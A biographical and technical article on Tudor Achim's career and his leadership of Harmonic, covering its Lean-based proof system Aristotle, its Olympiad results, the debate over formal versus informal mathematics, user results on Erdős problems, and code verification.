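# Tudor Achim: career before Harmonic and work as its chief executive

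## Who is Tudor Achim, and what did Achim do before Harmonic?

Tudor Achim is a computer scientist and the chief executive of Harmonic, an AI company. Achim started Harmonic in 2023 with Vlad Tenev, a co-founder of the stock-trading app Robinhood. The company builds Aristotle, an AI system that searches for mathematical proofs and writes them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Before founding Harmonic, Achim studied computer science at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, led the machine-learning team at the question-and-answer website Quora, and co-founded Helm.ai, which makes software for self-driving cars.

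### Formal proof, Lean and Mathlib

Mathematicians usually write informal proofs, which are in prose and leave small steps for the reader to fill in. A formal proof spells out every step in a language with exact rules so that a program can check it.

In ordinary programming, a function has input types (say, two whole numbers) and an output type. Lean represents a theorem as a function whose input types are the assumptions and whose output type is the conclusion. For the theorem that two even numbers have an even sum, the inputs are two whole numbers and a proof that each is even, and the output is a proof that their sum is even. To prove the theorem, one writes the body of the function. Lean accepts it only if it produces an output of the declared type.

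People writing new proofs use Mathlib, an open library of definitions and theorems that the Lean community writes, so they don't have to rebuild arithmetic each time. Lean confirms that a proof fits its formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement is the one they meant.

### Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and Quora

Achim holds a bachelor's degree in computer science from Carnegie Mellon and is a former PhD candidate at Stanford, according to *The Future of Formal Mathematics is Here*, a Stony Brook University notice for a talk. On a personal web page, Achim uses the term "PhD Student". Neither source mentions a completed doctorate.

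There is no reliable public record of the year of Achim's Carnegie Mellon degree, the years at Stanford and Quora, or the month Achim left Helm.ai, but Achim's publications give a few dates. The earliest on Achim's personal page is a 2014 paper, written with Pieter Abbeel and three others, on a large database of three-dimensional objects for robotics research. Achim then published three papers with the Stanford computer scientist Stefano Ermon, two in 2016 and one in 2018. Helm.ai dates from late 2016, so at least one of these papers came out after the company began.

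Achim's job at Quora is the hardest part of the career to document. Achim's own page leaves it out, and the job board Welcome to the Jungle gives the title as staff software engineer, a senior grade compatible with leading a team. Two of Quora's co-founders, Adam D'Angelo and Charlie Cheever, later invested in Helm.ai, which is consistent with Achim having had a good reputation at Quora.

### Counting solutions with random constraints

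In his Stanford research with Ermon, Achim worked on counting the ways to satisfy every constraint in a list of constraints on true-or-false variables.

The count matters because many probabilities are ratios of counts. Ermon's lecture slides, *Probabilistic Inference and Accuracy Guarantees*, give the example of a small model that links rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. The chance that the grass is wet is the number of configurations in which it is wet divided by the total number of configurations, with each one weighted by how likely it is. This can be done by hand for three variables, but a formula with 1,000 variables has about 10^300 possible assignments, which is too many to list. Random sampling is also impractical, because if 10^60 of the assignments are solutions, a random guess finds one with probability 10^−240.

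Ermon explains the way round this with the example of a hall full of people. Everyone raises a hand and tosses a coin, and anyone who gets tails lowers their hand. Those with a hand still up toss again, until about one hand is left. About half the hands go down each round, so you can estimate the size of the crowd from the number of rounds. With 1,024 people, about 512 hands stay up after one round, 256 after two, and one after ten, so ten rounds suggest a crowd of about 2^10, or 1,024.

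In a formula, a random parity constraint replaces the coin. The method picks each variable with probability one half, then requires that an odd number of the picked variables be true. Any given solution meets this requirement with probability one half, so each added constraint keeps about half of the solutions, and ten of them reduce 1,024 solutions to about one. At every stage, an ordinary solver, a program that looks for a single satisfying assignment, checks whether any solutions are left, so there is no need to list them.

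Parity constraints are hard for solvers to handle. Changing any one variable in the constraint reverses the result, so a solver can deduce almost nothing from it until it has fixed the last variable. Shorter constraints are easier but give less accurate counts.

In *Beyond Parity Constraints* (2016), Achim, Sabharwal and Ermon looked for other constraints that could replace parity. To predict which ones would work, they used Fourier analysis, which in this setting means writing a true-or-false function as a weighted sum of parities. The weights give the function's noise sensitivity, which is the chance that its value changes when each input flips with some small probability p. High noise sensitivity is useful because even two very similar solutions then get something close to separate coin tosses.

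The noise sensitivity of a parity of k variables is ½ − ½(1 − 2p)^k. If p is 0.1, a parity of four variables changes its value about 30% of the time, and a parity of ten variables about 45% of the time, close to the 50% of a fair coin. This also explains why short parity constraints are inaccurate.

No function does better than parity on this measure, so Achim and colleagues asked how much quality they could give up for speed. They proposed two substitutes for parity. A "majority" constraint holds when most of the chosen variables are true. A "tribes" constraint sorts variables into small groups and holds when every condition in at least one group is met.

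In the results that Ermon presents, tribes constraints ran one or two orders of magnitude faster than parity constraints. On one benchmark, the running time fell from 829 to 51, and the lower bound on the count improved from 34 to 39. On another, the time fell from 209 to 1, but the lower bound was 18, compared with 19 for parity and a true value of 24.

A reviewer for ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, pointed out that the new constraints give good lower bounds on the number of solutions but no useful upper bounds. The reviewer thought this was a pity because upper bounds are the hard ones to get.

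In the example with 1,024 solutions, the expected number of survivors after fifteen constraints is 1/32. If a solution does survive, that is strong evidence that there were more than 1,024 to begin with, and this inference requires only that the coins be fair. If nothing survives, concluding that there were few solutions also requires the coins to be close to independent, because otherwise a single toss may have eliminated a large cluster of similar solutions. Parity constraints rule that out, but tribes and majority constraints do not rule it out well enough. The same reviewer still called the paper "high-quality work", and other theorists soon used its Fourier approach to prove results about random constraint problems.

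### Helm.ai

Achim and Vlad Voroninski founded Helm.ai, Long (2020) reported in *Driverless Car AI Software Company Helm.ai Raises $13 Million*. Honda (2025), a customer and investor, says the company was founded in November 2016. Voroninski was chief executive and Achim was chief technology officer. Helm.ai makes software for carmakers to put in their own vehicles, ranging from driver assistance, which a person must keep supervising, to Level 4 automation, where the car drives itself within set conditions.

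Helm.ai's main technical bet was on how it trained its neural networks. The usual approach is supervised learning, in which people mark the lanes, cars and pedestrians in video images and a network learns to reproduce the marks. This is slow and expensive, and the unusual situations that matter most for safety have the fewest marked examples. Some companies fill the gap with computer simulations, which are useful only if they closely resemble real roads.

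The company claimed to need neither. It described its method, Deep Teaching, in an undated announcement, *Helm.ai Pioneers Breakthrough… “Deep Teaching” of Neural Networks*. Deep Teaching is a form of unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from data without labels. Helm.ai first applied it to lane detection. It trained a network on tens of millions of images from thousands of dashcam videos, with no human annotation, and reported that the network detected lanes despite rain, fog, glare and faded markings. The company also built a car that steered itself along steep, winding mountain roads with one camera and one graphics processor, without maps, satellite positioning or laser sensors. Its training data included nothing from those roads. Helm.ai then extended the method to other tasks, including judging distance from a single camera and modelling what pedestrians intend to do.

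The argument for all this was that driving requires a very low error rate. A system that inspects products on a factory line can be right 90 to 99% of the time without serious consequences. For a car, in Helm.ai's view, anything below 99.999999% could be catastrophic, and no company can pay people to label enough images to reach that accuracy.

That is a reasonable argument for wanting such a method, but the announcement is publicity and weak evidence that the method works. It mentions public benchmarks without naming them and gives no error rates. It also doesn't explain the most interesting part, which is where the network's corrections come from if neither people nor simulators supply them.

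The public sources do not show how much of Deep Teaching was Achim's work and how much was the other founder's. The announcement quotes Voroninski and Quora's D'Angelo, an investor, but does not mention Achim. Achim was chief technology officer, and someone in that role would normally have a large part in such a project.

Achim's company Helm.ai raised $13 million in seed funding in March 2020. Long lists more than a dozen individuals who invested, including the basketball player Kevin Durant, the retired general David Petraeus, and Vlad Tenev, who founded Harmonic with Achim about three years later.

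Helm.ai has continued to operate without Achim. Honda has worked with the company since 2019 and first invested in 2022, according to Honda Xcelerator Ventures, the carmaker's start-up programme. Honda plans to use the driver assistance they developed together in models launching around 2027. In October 2026, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that, by Helm.ai's own figures, the company had $70 million in commercial contracts over twelve months and was approaching operational breakeven before its software goes into mass-produced cars.

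### Generating proteins

Achim's last paper before Harmonic, *Protein Structure and Sequence Generation with Equivariant Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Anand and Achim, May 2022), presented an AI system for designing proteins. The paper lists a Stanford address for Achim, but this does not prove that Achim was still enrolled there.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and what it does in a cell depends heavily on the three-dimensional shape it folds into. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 had recently made great progress in predicting that shape from the chain. Namrata Anand and Achim wanted instead to invent new shapes, along with chains that would fold into them.

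Anand and Achim used a diffusion model, the kind of system behind many image generators. In training, noise is added to real examples step by step until only noise remains, and a network learns to remove it. To make something new, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. Anand and Achim used 1,000 steps for a protein's structure.

Images suit this method because they are grids of pixels with a fixed way up. Proteins have no grid and no natural orientation, and a small error in one place can make the whole structure impossible. Anand and Achim therefore described each amino acid in the chain by four things, and gave each its own kind of noise:

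- The position of its central carbon atom. Here ordinary random displacement works.
- The direction in which it faces, which is a rotation. Simply adding random numbers to a rotation does not work, so they turned it part of the way towards a randomly chosen one. More elaborate mathematics existed for this step, but in their experiments the shortcut was enough.
- Its type, out of 20. They hid a growing share of the types and had the network fill in the blanks.
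- Up to four angles that fix the shape of its side chain, which they moved around a circle towards random values.

For the orientation problem, they used invariant point attention, a component taken from AlphaFold2. It makes the network's corrections rotate with the input protein, so the network does not have to learn the same shape again from every angle.

A user guides the model with a short description of the order and length of the protein's helices, sheets and loops, and of which ones should lie next to each other. Many different proteins can fit one description. Anand and Achim wanted this so that a designer could generate many candidates, adjust the description and try again.

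They trained the model on 53,414 protein domains (compact units of structure) and held back 4,372 more from 78 classes of shape absent from the training data. For four test cases from those classes, the model produced varied, physically plausible structures. Their bond lengths and angles were close to those of natural proteins, although nobody had programmed in rules for them. The model chose amino acids for a given backbone about as well as existing methods did, and roughly ten times faster. They used only single graphics processors on Google's cloud service.

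Anand and Achim ran all of their tests on a computer. A designed protein is useful only if its chain folds into the intended shape, which they described as the ultimate goal but had not shown. Their main results came from separate models for structure, amino acids and side chains, and they expected better samples from a version in which each part could use information from the others. They also raised a safety concern that AI might speed up protein design so much that researchers would find it harder to regulate themselves.

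Other researchers soon developed diffusion models for proteins too. *Ophiuchus* (2023), a paper on a later protein model, cites Anand and Achim's method alongside two of these, Chroma and RFDiffusion.

### A computer scientist's training

None of the five papers on Achim's page is about Lean, formal proof or pure mathematics. The counting work comes closest, because it relies on solvers whose answers come with a guarantee. In slides, Ermon contrasts that kind of reasoning with the faster, looser methods common in machine learning. The papers don't show whether this work led to the idea for Harmonic. Achim also had experience from Helm.ai of building a research company around software whose mistakes can kill people.

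Achim had no research record in mathematics before Harmonic. "I'm not a mathematician myself," Achim told DataCamp, an online school for data and AI skills, in August 2026.

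## Why did Achim found Harmonic, and how has Achim led its research?

Achim was thinking about automated proof before Helm.ai existed. In 2015 and 2016, Achim and a close friend discussed whether theorems could be proved with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks repeatedly and learns from the attempts that succeed. Achim recalled these discussions in 2024 on *Training Data*, a podcast from Sequoia Capital, which is an investor in Harmonic.

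The trouble was that the next step of a proof can be almost anything, and no AI system of the time was good at choosing from an unlimited set. A Go program, by comparison, chooses among at most 361 points on a board. By 2023 language models could handle unlimited choices, because they build up text piece by piece and can therefore write any step. Lean had also improved, with version 4 officially released in September 2023 and Mathlib now a large stock of theorems to build on. Achim says these two developments are why they started the company when they did.

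### The 100,000-page proof

Achim described the thought experiment behind Harmonic's founding in February 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution podcast's episode *Mathematical Superintelligence*. In 2023, AI models were bad at high-school mathematics, but a year earlier they had been bad at elementary-school mathematics. Achim imagined that they kept improving for ten years, and that someone then asked one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and got back 100,000 pages.

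Achim thought you might as well throw away a 100,000-page argument written by a model, because it probably contains a mistake and nobody could take it in anyway. At ten minutes a page, one person reading full time would need about eight years to finish it. A model that made only one mistake every 10,000 pages would still have made about ten.

From this, Achim and Tenev hypothesized that writing mathematics formally would let people trust and digest what a model produced, and that it would make reinforcement learning more efficient because Lean can check each attempt automatically. They called their goal mathematical superintelligence, which Tenev describes as AI combined with formal tools that verify its work.

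Achim chose mathematics for a model to practise partly because there is always a harder theorem to prove, whereas a program that learns a board game by playing against itself eventually finds the best strategy and stops improving. He expected skill in mathematics to carry over to science and engineering, as it often does in people. Tenev thinks it may also carry over to history essays, but Achim doubts this.

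While working on Harmonic, Achim learned that the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz had imagined something similar in the late 1600s: an exact language, an automatic way to draw conclusions in it, and an encyclopedia of results to build on.

### Achim and Tenev

Tenev is Harmonic's executive chairman and also chief executive of Robinhood, a post that Summation's *Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim on mathematical superintelligence* (2026) still listed in March 2026. Tenev, not Achim, has the mathematical training, with a Stanford degree and one year of a PhD at UCLA, where the mathematician Terence Tao was one of Tenev's teachers.

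In joint interviews with Tenev, Achim usually takes the questions about how the system works, and he answered Lean users' technical questions after the 2025 Olympiad. Both fit a chief executive who is close to the research, but public sources do not show who made which decision. Tenev describes the early choice between formal and informal mathematics as joint, and according to Harmonic's website, the company began with a question that both founders asked on the same day.

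### How Aristotle works

*Aristotle* (Achim, Best, Bietti and colleagues, 2025), a paper from October 2025, gives the fullest description of the system. Its 23 contributors are listed alphabetically, so Achim's position as first author does not indicate how much of the work Achim did.

The core of Aristotle is a search program that tries to fill the gaps in a Lean file. A large language model generates the next piece of code, and Lean runs it and returns what remains to be proved. The model also estimates how promising each position is, and these estimates guide the search. Chess and Go programs work in much the same way.

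Unlike a game, a proof can include steps that split a problem into cases. For example, Aristotle might split a statement about whole numbers into one case for even numbers and one for odd numbers, and the step succeeds only if both cases are proved. The search therefore picks the step that looks most promising, then starts with the case that looks hardest. If that case is hopeless, Aristotle can drop the step without spending time on the other one. It can also try to disprove a goal, and it abandons the goal if it succeeds.

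Harmonic started with a language model already trained on a large body of text, then trained it further on the proofs that its own searches found. A better model finds harder proofs, which become new training data. In 2024 Achim said such data was almost the only usable kind, because Mathlib's proofs are too general and compact to teach problem solving. Achim also pointed out that Lean accepts or rejects a proof but doesn't show whether a failed attempt was close. Aristotle has to learn to estimate this, and Harmonic trained it on positions that the search had proved, disproved or failed to prove after a serious effort.

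For harder theorems, a second system plans the proof in ordinary language:

1. A language model writes an informal proof.
2. It breaks the proof into lemmas, which are smaller statements that lead up to the theorem.
3. It translates the lemmas into Lean and corrects the ones that Lean rejects.
4. The search program tries to prove the lemmas, and then uses them to try to prove the theorem.
5. If that fails, the language model gets the list back with each lemma marked as proved or unproved. It keeps the proved ones, adds new ones, and the cycle starts again.

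Achim says the informal system makes "enormous quantities of mistakes" and calls it a form of context management because it lets the search work on a small step without tracking the whole plan. The mistakes matter less because Aristotle can fix some of them while formalizing a proof in Lean. In one Olympiad problem, its informal proof confused a sequence that always decreases with one that decreases at some point. The argument failed in Lean as written, and Aristotle repaired it.

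A separate solver, Yuclid, handles geometry. It works outside Lean and follows the approach of Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry. It checks numerically which geometric rules fit a diagram, then combines those rules with algebra to derive new facts until it reaches the goal. Achim calls this kind of system "really a grinder" because it tries every possible conclusion.

Aristotle can also learn while it works on a problem. If a round of attempts fails, Harmonic retrains the model on the records of those attempts, a method called test-time training, and runs it again. Before the Olympiad, the retrained model solved difficult problems that the original had failed to solve with the same search budget.

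All this describes the 2025 version of Aristotle. In February 2026, Achim said that it now looked "quite different" and that Harmonic had consolidated and improved many of its parts.

### The 2025 Olympiad

Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a score that earns a human contestant a gold medal. Harmonic's staff translated the six problem statements into Lean by hand, and Aristotle did all later translation itself. When a problem asked for an unknown value, a separate language model with programming tools proposed candidate answers, and Aristotle then had to prove the answer correct.

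To get this result, Harmonic used a model with more than 200 billion parameters, ran many copies of the lemma system in parallel, and retrained the model along the way. The paper gives no running time. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI reported that its model had worked under the contestants' rules, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Harmonic's score is therefore evidence of what Aristotle could solve, but not of how it would do under exam conditions.

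No human graders marked the proofs. In *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, Harmonic announced that the proofs "critically did not require human checking" because Lean had verified them. Lean users checked parts of them in Meiburg's *Harmonic: IMO Livestream* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, and found that the proofs of two problems relied on native_decide, a command that makes Lean run a compiled program and accept the result. Accepting such a proof requires trusting Lean's whole compiler as well as the small core program that normally checks proofs.

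Kim Morrison reviewed the uses of the command and thought they were correct, but found it "not reassuring" that two of them triggered internal errors and relied on default values. Achim replied in the thread that Harmonic rarely found correctness problems with the command, reported any it did find, and could switch it off with little loss of performance. Joseph Myers, who has written formal proofs of Olympiad problems for Mathlib, was not persuaded. Myers thought that a proof that needs this kind of manual review counts as informal.

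The proofs are very probably right. But for these two problems, Harmonic's statement about human checking was too strong.

Myers also asked why Harmonic had written its own Lean versions of the problems. Achim answered that there were no official Lean statements because there was no official AI competition. Myers believed the organisers had been ready to supply them if any company wanted them.

The contest was also a poor test of new abilities. Epoch AI's *We Didn't Learn Much from the IMO* says five of the problems were easy to medium by Olympiad standards and the sixth was "brutal". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Harmonic all solved the same five and missed the sixth, so the scores do not show which system was best.

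### Cheaper proofs in the future

Achim says Harmonic judges a training method by how it affects the amount of computing future proofs need. This matters because a model can solve easy problems by brute force, and if it is rewarded for that, it never learns the methods that harder problems require.

In an invented example, a brute-force proof takes 10 units of computing and the model learns nothing from it. The next 100 problems also take 10 units each, for a total of 1,010. A different proof takes 50 units, but the model learns a reusable lemma from it, so the next 100 problems take only 2 units each, for a total of 250. The second proof uses 40 more units but saves 8 on each later problem, so it makes up the difference after five problems.

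Nobody knows in advance which problems will come up or how much a lemma will help with them. Achim says that Harmonic's researchers strike the balance by intuition, so this is more a guiding principle than a formula. The 2025 paper describes two of Harmonic's practices that fit it, filtering trivial proofs out of the training data and removing unnecessary steps from finished proofs.

Other AI companies pay experts to compare model outputs. Asked whether mathematicians judged Aristotle's proofs for elegance, Achim said Harmonic had done "essentially zero" of that. To explain this, Achim cited "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that general methods with a lot of computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject.

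Achim accepts that starting from a pretrained model, which has learned from human writing, could bias the system towards human ways of doing mathematics. He says Harmonic experiments with mixing in systems that have not learned from people. So far, he says, the bias has not been what holds Aristotle back.

Achim is also relaxed about hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with confidence. A model has to guess to find something that no human has written down, and most of its guesses will be wrong. Wrong guesses are tolerable because Lean keeps them out of the finished proof, so they only use up computing time. This depends on keeping the guessing separate from the checking. Achim argues in The AI Report's podcast episode *The math proof that was wrong for 2 years* that AI should never grade its own work.

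### Has formal mathematics won?

Achim said in February 2026, "In our view, the debate on formal versus informal is settled." Recent Olympiad results are less clear-cut. In 2024, a set of Google DeepMind systems that included AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold (Google DeepMind, 2024). A year later, the company won gold with a version of its Gemini model that wrote proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI did the same with a general-purpose model.

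Achim acknowledged that informal methods have some uses and that the most efficient way to train a model is still debatable. There are three separate claims here: that formal output is easier to trust, that formal training is more efficient, and that a specialized company can keep up with the makers of general-purpose models.

Achim's argument about trust is well supported. Human judges had to grade OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's proofs, which is feasible for five Olympiad solutions but not for 100,000 pages. A mathematician wrote in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that a reader of a Lean proof would only have to understand the terms in the theorem's statement. Formal checking also catches errors that experts miss. When Harmonic ran Aristotle on a few chapters of Terence Tao's Lean-based analysis textbook, Aristotle found four exercises that were false as written and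 gave a counterexample to each.

The formal statement itself can still be wrong. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system on a public collection of conjectures in Lean. The system "disproved" the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians had already proved, because the Lean translation left out one of the conjecture's assumptions.

Formal proofs can also be hard to follow. Aristotle's proof of the first 2025 Olympiad problem is 96,000 characters long. One forum user found that the longest Olympiad proof in a collection of earlier Lean solutions had 47,000, though the contributors had worked to shorten those proofs.

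The evidence that formal training is more efficient is weaker. Achim points out that Harmonic matched much richer companies at the Olympiad. That is suggestive, but the *Aristotle* paper does not report what the run cost, and Aristotle owed part of its ability to a model pretrained on ordinary text. A fair test would be to train the same model both ways on the same budget, and Achim does not cite one.

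The hardest question for Harmonic is whether a specialist can keep up with general-purpose models. Moalla and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, tested whether those models need elaborate proof systems around them. Their program, h1, gives a model a Lean file, error messages and tools for searching Mathlib. If the finished proof fails a check, the model summarizes what it has found and continues until it succeeds or the money runs out. h1 uses no tree search, and nobody tells the model to break the problem into lemmas.

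This simple loop did about as well as specialized systems, and sometimes better:

| Test | h1 with a general-purpose model | Specialized system |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench: 672 undergraduate competition problems | 598 solved, at $1.08 per problem | Goedel-Architect, same model, best of four runs: 597, at $1.47 |
| FATE-X: 100 advanced algebra problems | 43 solved | Leanstral 1.5: 34 |
| FormalQualBench: 23 theorems at PhD-exam level | 9 solved | MerLean, same model: 10 |
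| IMO 2026: 6 problems | 6 solved, at about $8 per problem | AxiomProver: 6, cost not reported |

The h1 results in the table come from several models, and nobody outside the companies that make them knows how much Lean was in their training data. Specialized systems also still had a few advantages. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved one open problem that h1 failed to solve in sixteen attempts.

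Moalla and colleagues present their results as an example of the bitter lesson, which Achim also invokes. In their reading, it counts against systems in which people prescribe how a model should search and plan, and the 2025 version of Aristotle was such a system. Their paper shows that an outsider with a good general-purpose model can now achieve a lot without Harmonic's methods. It does not show that Aristotle has fallen behind, because Aristotle is not among the systems they list for comparison and Harmonic had rebuilt it by then.

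The largest companies can also use far more computing power. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026). About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to Moalla and colleagues. A company of Harmonic's size would struggle to match that much computing power.

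A company that knows Lean well could still specialize in building tools around other companies' models. On 100 PutnamBench problems, with the same model and a limit of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 and another simple loop solved 18. The main difference was how efficiently each let the model work with Lean.

In early 2026, some users were already having OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro write an informal proof and then giving it to Aristotle to formalize, as the host of The Cognitive Revolution told Achim. Harmonic benefits from this when general-purpose models get better at mathematics, but users would no longer need Aristotle for this step if those models also got good enough at Lean to formalize the proofs themselves.

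## How has Achim turned the research into a product?

Achim said on The Cognitive Revolution that Harmonic had two options for Aristotle after the 2025 Olympiad. It could keep the system in-house, hire strong mathematicians to work with it in secret and announce their results. Or it could let outsiders use Aristotle on whatever they liked.

Harmonic opened it to users, and Achim's main reason was that the company should not decide which mathematics is important. If users pick the problems, their submissions show what they care about. By February 2026 the submissions were mostly in computer science, cryptography and some branches of number theory, with a spell of graph theory conjectures. Tenev added that the credit and most of the value should go to the people using such tools, and that Harmonic would never have taken on so many projects itself.

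Opening Aristotle to users also benefits Harmonic commercially. The company stores their queries and asked them to report the system's limitations, so it learns where Aristotle fails on real work.

### A release in stages

Harmonic first released Aristotle's API, the interface through which users' own programs can send it work, in October 2025. Harmonic's website dates public access to that month, while Achim has said November. Kudryashov (2025), in *Discussion thread for Aristotle API*, shows that sign-ups opened on 8 October. Harmonic let people in gradually, and a week later it had admitted about a third of applicants. In November it added support for problems written in plain English. By 10 January 2026 the waitlist was gone and anyone could get access immediately.

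At first, users sent in Lean files with gaps marked "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean accept a statement without a proof. Aristotle tried to replace each "sorry" with a proof. In *Sign Up for the Aristotle API!* (2025), a forum thread from launch day, Chris Hughes reported that Aristotle had proved a formula he had tried and failed to prove. The formula gives the volume of a simplex, which generalizes triangles and tetrahedra to any number of dimensions.

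Other early users had problems. One could not verify a program because Aristotle ran on an older version of Lean that lacked the necessary tool. Another noticed that the terms of use seemed to ban users from ever building a competing product, even without using Aristotle. Harmonic rewrote the terms nine days later.

Achim answered some of the complaints himself. In *Aristotle's waitlist is gone*, Sharpe (2026) wrote that Aristotle filled gaps faster than he could but that its proofs weren't very nice-looking. Achim asked what Harmonic could improve. Sharpe posted a five-line proof by Aristotle next to a two-line one written by hand, and Achim agreed that the shorter one looked "a lot better".

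In January 2026, Harmonic also announced research sponsorships for mathematicians, according to the company timeline in its *Building the world's most advanced reasoning engine*.

### Erdős problems

The best-known results from Aristotle's users concern problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and collected on a public website. Problem 728, about when one product of factorials divides another, is a useful example because each contributor's role is well documented.

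On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. But the problem's wording on the website was vague, and it was unclear what Erdős had meant to ask. After some feedback, GPT-5.2 Pro produced an argument for a stricter version of the problem, and Aristotle turned that into a formal proof on 6 January. Boris Alexeev then ran Aristotle on its own proof to simplify it.

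GPT-5.2 Pro supplied the informal argument, and Aristotle supplied the complete proof that Lean could check. People chose the problem, helped clarify it and ran the two systems. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a write-up of the Lean proof in ordinary mathematical language, reports that nobody had found an earlier solution in the literature. Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*.

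Tao also warned against reading too much into such results. Erdős problems vary enormously in difficulty, and a problem open for fifty years may be one that nobody seriously tried. Failed attempts also rarely get published. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported in early 2026 that a database of AI attempts on these problems showed a success rate of one to two percent. Scientific American counted about 100 problems that had moved to "solved" with AI help since the previous October, but in most cases the AI had helped by searching the literature.

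Aristotle can do more than translate proofs into Lean. For *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT drafted a proof that relied on the false assumption that a certain rule always sent different inputs to different outputs. Aristotle still produced a complete Lean proof, which confused the researchers when they later noticed the mistake in ChatGPT's draft. They translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had replaced the rule with one that worked. The published paper uses Aristotle's version.

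That is a real mathematical contribution. It is also slightly unnerving that the authors had a correct proof for some time without knowing what it contained.

Achim said in February 2026 that people were uploading the full text of mathematics papers, running Aristotle a few times and getting a formal version back. But *LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper on a competing system, reports that Aristotle failed on two papers about Erdős problems after tens of hours, while the competing system proved all 258 lemmas and theorems it had set out. Two papers chosen by a competitor are a small and possibly unfair sample, but the result shows that formalizing a research paper was not yet routine for Aristotle.

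### The Grasshopper problem

*Using the Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (Lau, 2026) describes one failure in much more detail. Lau, a researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, gave Aristotle the last problem of the 2009 Olympiad, which was the hardest that year, with an average score of 0.168 out of 7.

A grasshopper starts at 0 on a number line and makes n jumps to the right, all of different lengths. There are n − 1 forbidden points, and the point it reaches after all n jumps is not one of them. The task is to prove that the grasshopper can always order its jumps to avoid every forbidden point. With jumps of 1, 2 and 3 and forbidden points at 1 and 3, for example, the only order that works is 2, 3, 1, which lands the grasshopper on 2, 5 and 6.

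Lau wrote the problem in English and asked for a complete proof, with every auxiliary lemma proved and no appeal to the result as a known theorem. Aristotle ran for about eight hours. It wrote a correct and slightly more general statement of the theorem in Lean, then tried the following strategy:

1. Give each order of jumps a score by adding up the landing points that are not forbidden, and take an order with the highest score.
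2. Suppose this order still lands on a forbidden point. Swapping the jump that leads there with the next one changes only that landing point.
3. The new landing point must be forbidden too. Otherwise it would add to the score, and the order would not have had the highest score to begin with.
4. Show that such swaps produce at least n different forbidden points. This is a contradiction, because there are fewer than n.

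Aristotle proved four lemmas, which cover the first three steps. It did not prove the fourth step, which is difficult because different swaps may lead to the same point, and the main theorem ended in "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

The file still compiled, so someone who checked only that would have thought the problem was solved. Aristotle did report the missing counting step in its summary, but a user has to read the summary to find out.

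This was one run on one very hard problem, so it is weak evidence of how often Aristotle fails. Lau's more useful finding is that Aristotle handled each local calculation but could not combine them into a global argument.

### From theorems to programs

Achim thinks programmers already do something close to mathematics. When writing a loop, a programmer reasons that inputs in a certain range must lead to outputs in a certain range. A proof covers every case instead of the few that tests check. By February 2026, he said, users were asking Aristotle whether two inputs to a cryptographic program could give the same output, and whether any sequence of inputs could make an autopilot unstable.

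Harmonic's first published result in this area was on VERINA, a benchmark from researchers at UC Berkeley and Meta. In the part Harmonic used, each problem comes with a short program, a precondition (what the program may assume about its input) and a postcondition (what must be true of its output). The task is to prove or disprove that the program always meets the postcondition.

In December 2025, Harmonic announced a score of 96.8% on the VERINA benchmark. According to Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*, Aristotle proved 160 of the 189 statements and disproved 23, leaving six unresolved. The score is the share of statements that Aristotle either proved or disproved, and about 85% of the programs were shown to match their specifications. Aristotle did not have to write the programs or the specifications. Harmonic compared Aristotle with the language models that VERINA's creators had tested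 when they built the benchmark, so the comparison does not cover newer models.

One of the 23 failures involved a program that picks the k most frequent numbers in a list. Aristotle found a counterexample in the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4 with k = 2. Both 4 and 1 occur twice, and the program did not follow the specification's rule for ordering ties. Harmonic blames the specification, but the counterexample shows only that the program and the specification do not match, so a person has to decide which one to fix.

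### From C code to a checked proof

On 27 October 2026, Harmonic extended Aristotle to C, a programming language common in operating systems and devices, and to Verilog, which engineers use to describe the circuits on a chip. Harmonic's product page, *Aristotle*, illustrates the process with Heartbleed, a famous security bug from 2014. A user could send a server a short message and claim that it was much longer. The server would send back a reply of the claimed length, filling the remainder with the next data in its memory, which could include passwords.

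The property to prove is that the response is never longer than the request. In simplified form, verification goes like this:

1. A compiler translates the C code into Lean. It contains no AI and always gives the same translation for the same code. It uses separation logic, a method for reasoning about which parts of memory a program may touch.
2. If the programmer has already written the property into the code as an assertion, the compiler translates that too. If the programmer describes it in English, Aristotle writes the Lean theorem.
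3. Aristotle searches for a proof, and Lean checks each step. For a repaired program that rejects false lengths, there are two cases. If the claimed length is greater than the real one, the server sends nothing. If not, the reply is no longer than the claimed length, which is no longer than the request.
4. The user gets one of three results. "Proved" comes with a list of assumptions. "Refuted" comes with an input that makes the program fail, such as a 5-byte message that claims to have 500 bytes. "Unresolved" means that Aristotle could not settle the question.

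Harmonic says that a result "never rests on the AI being right". This is true of the proof but not quite true of the whole process, because the AI may write the theorem in step 2, and a person still has to check the theorem.

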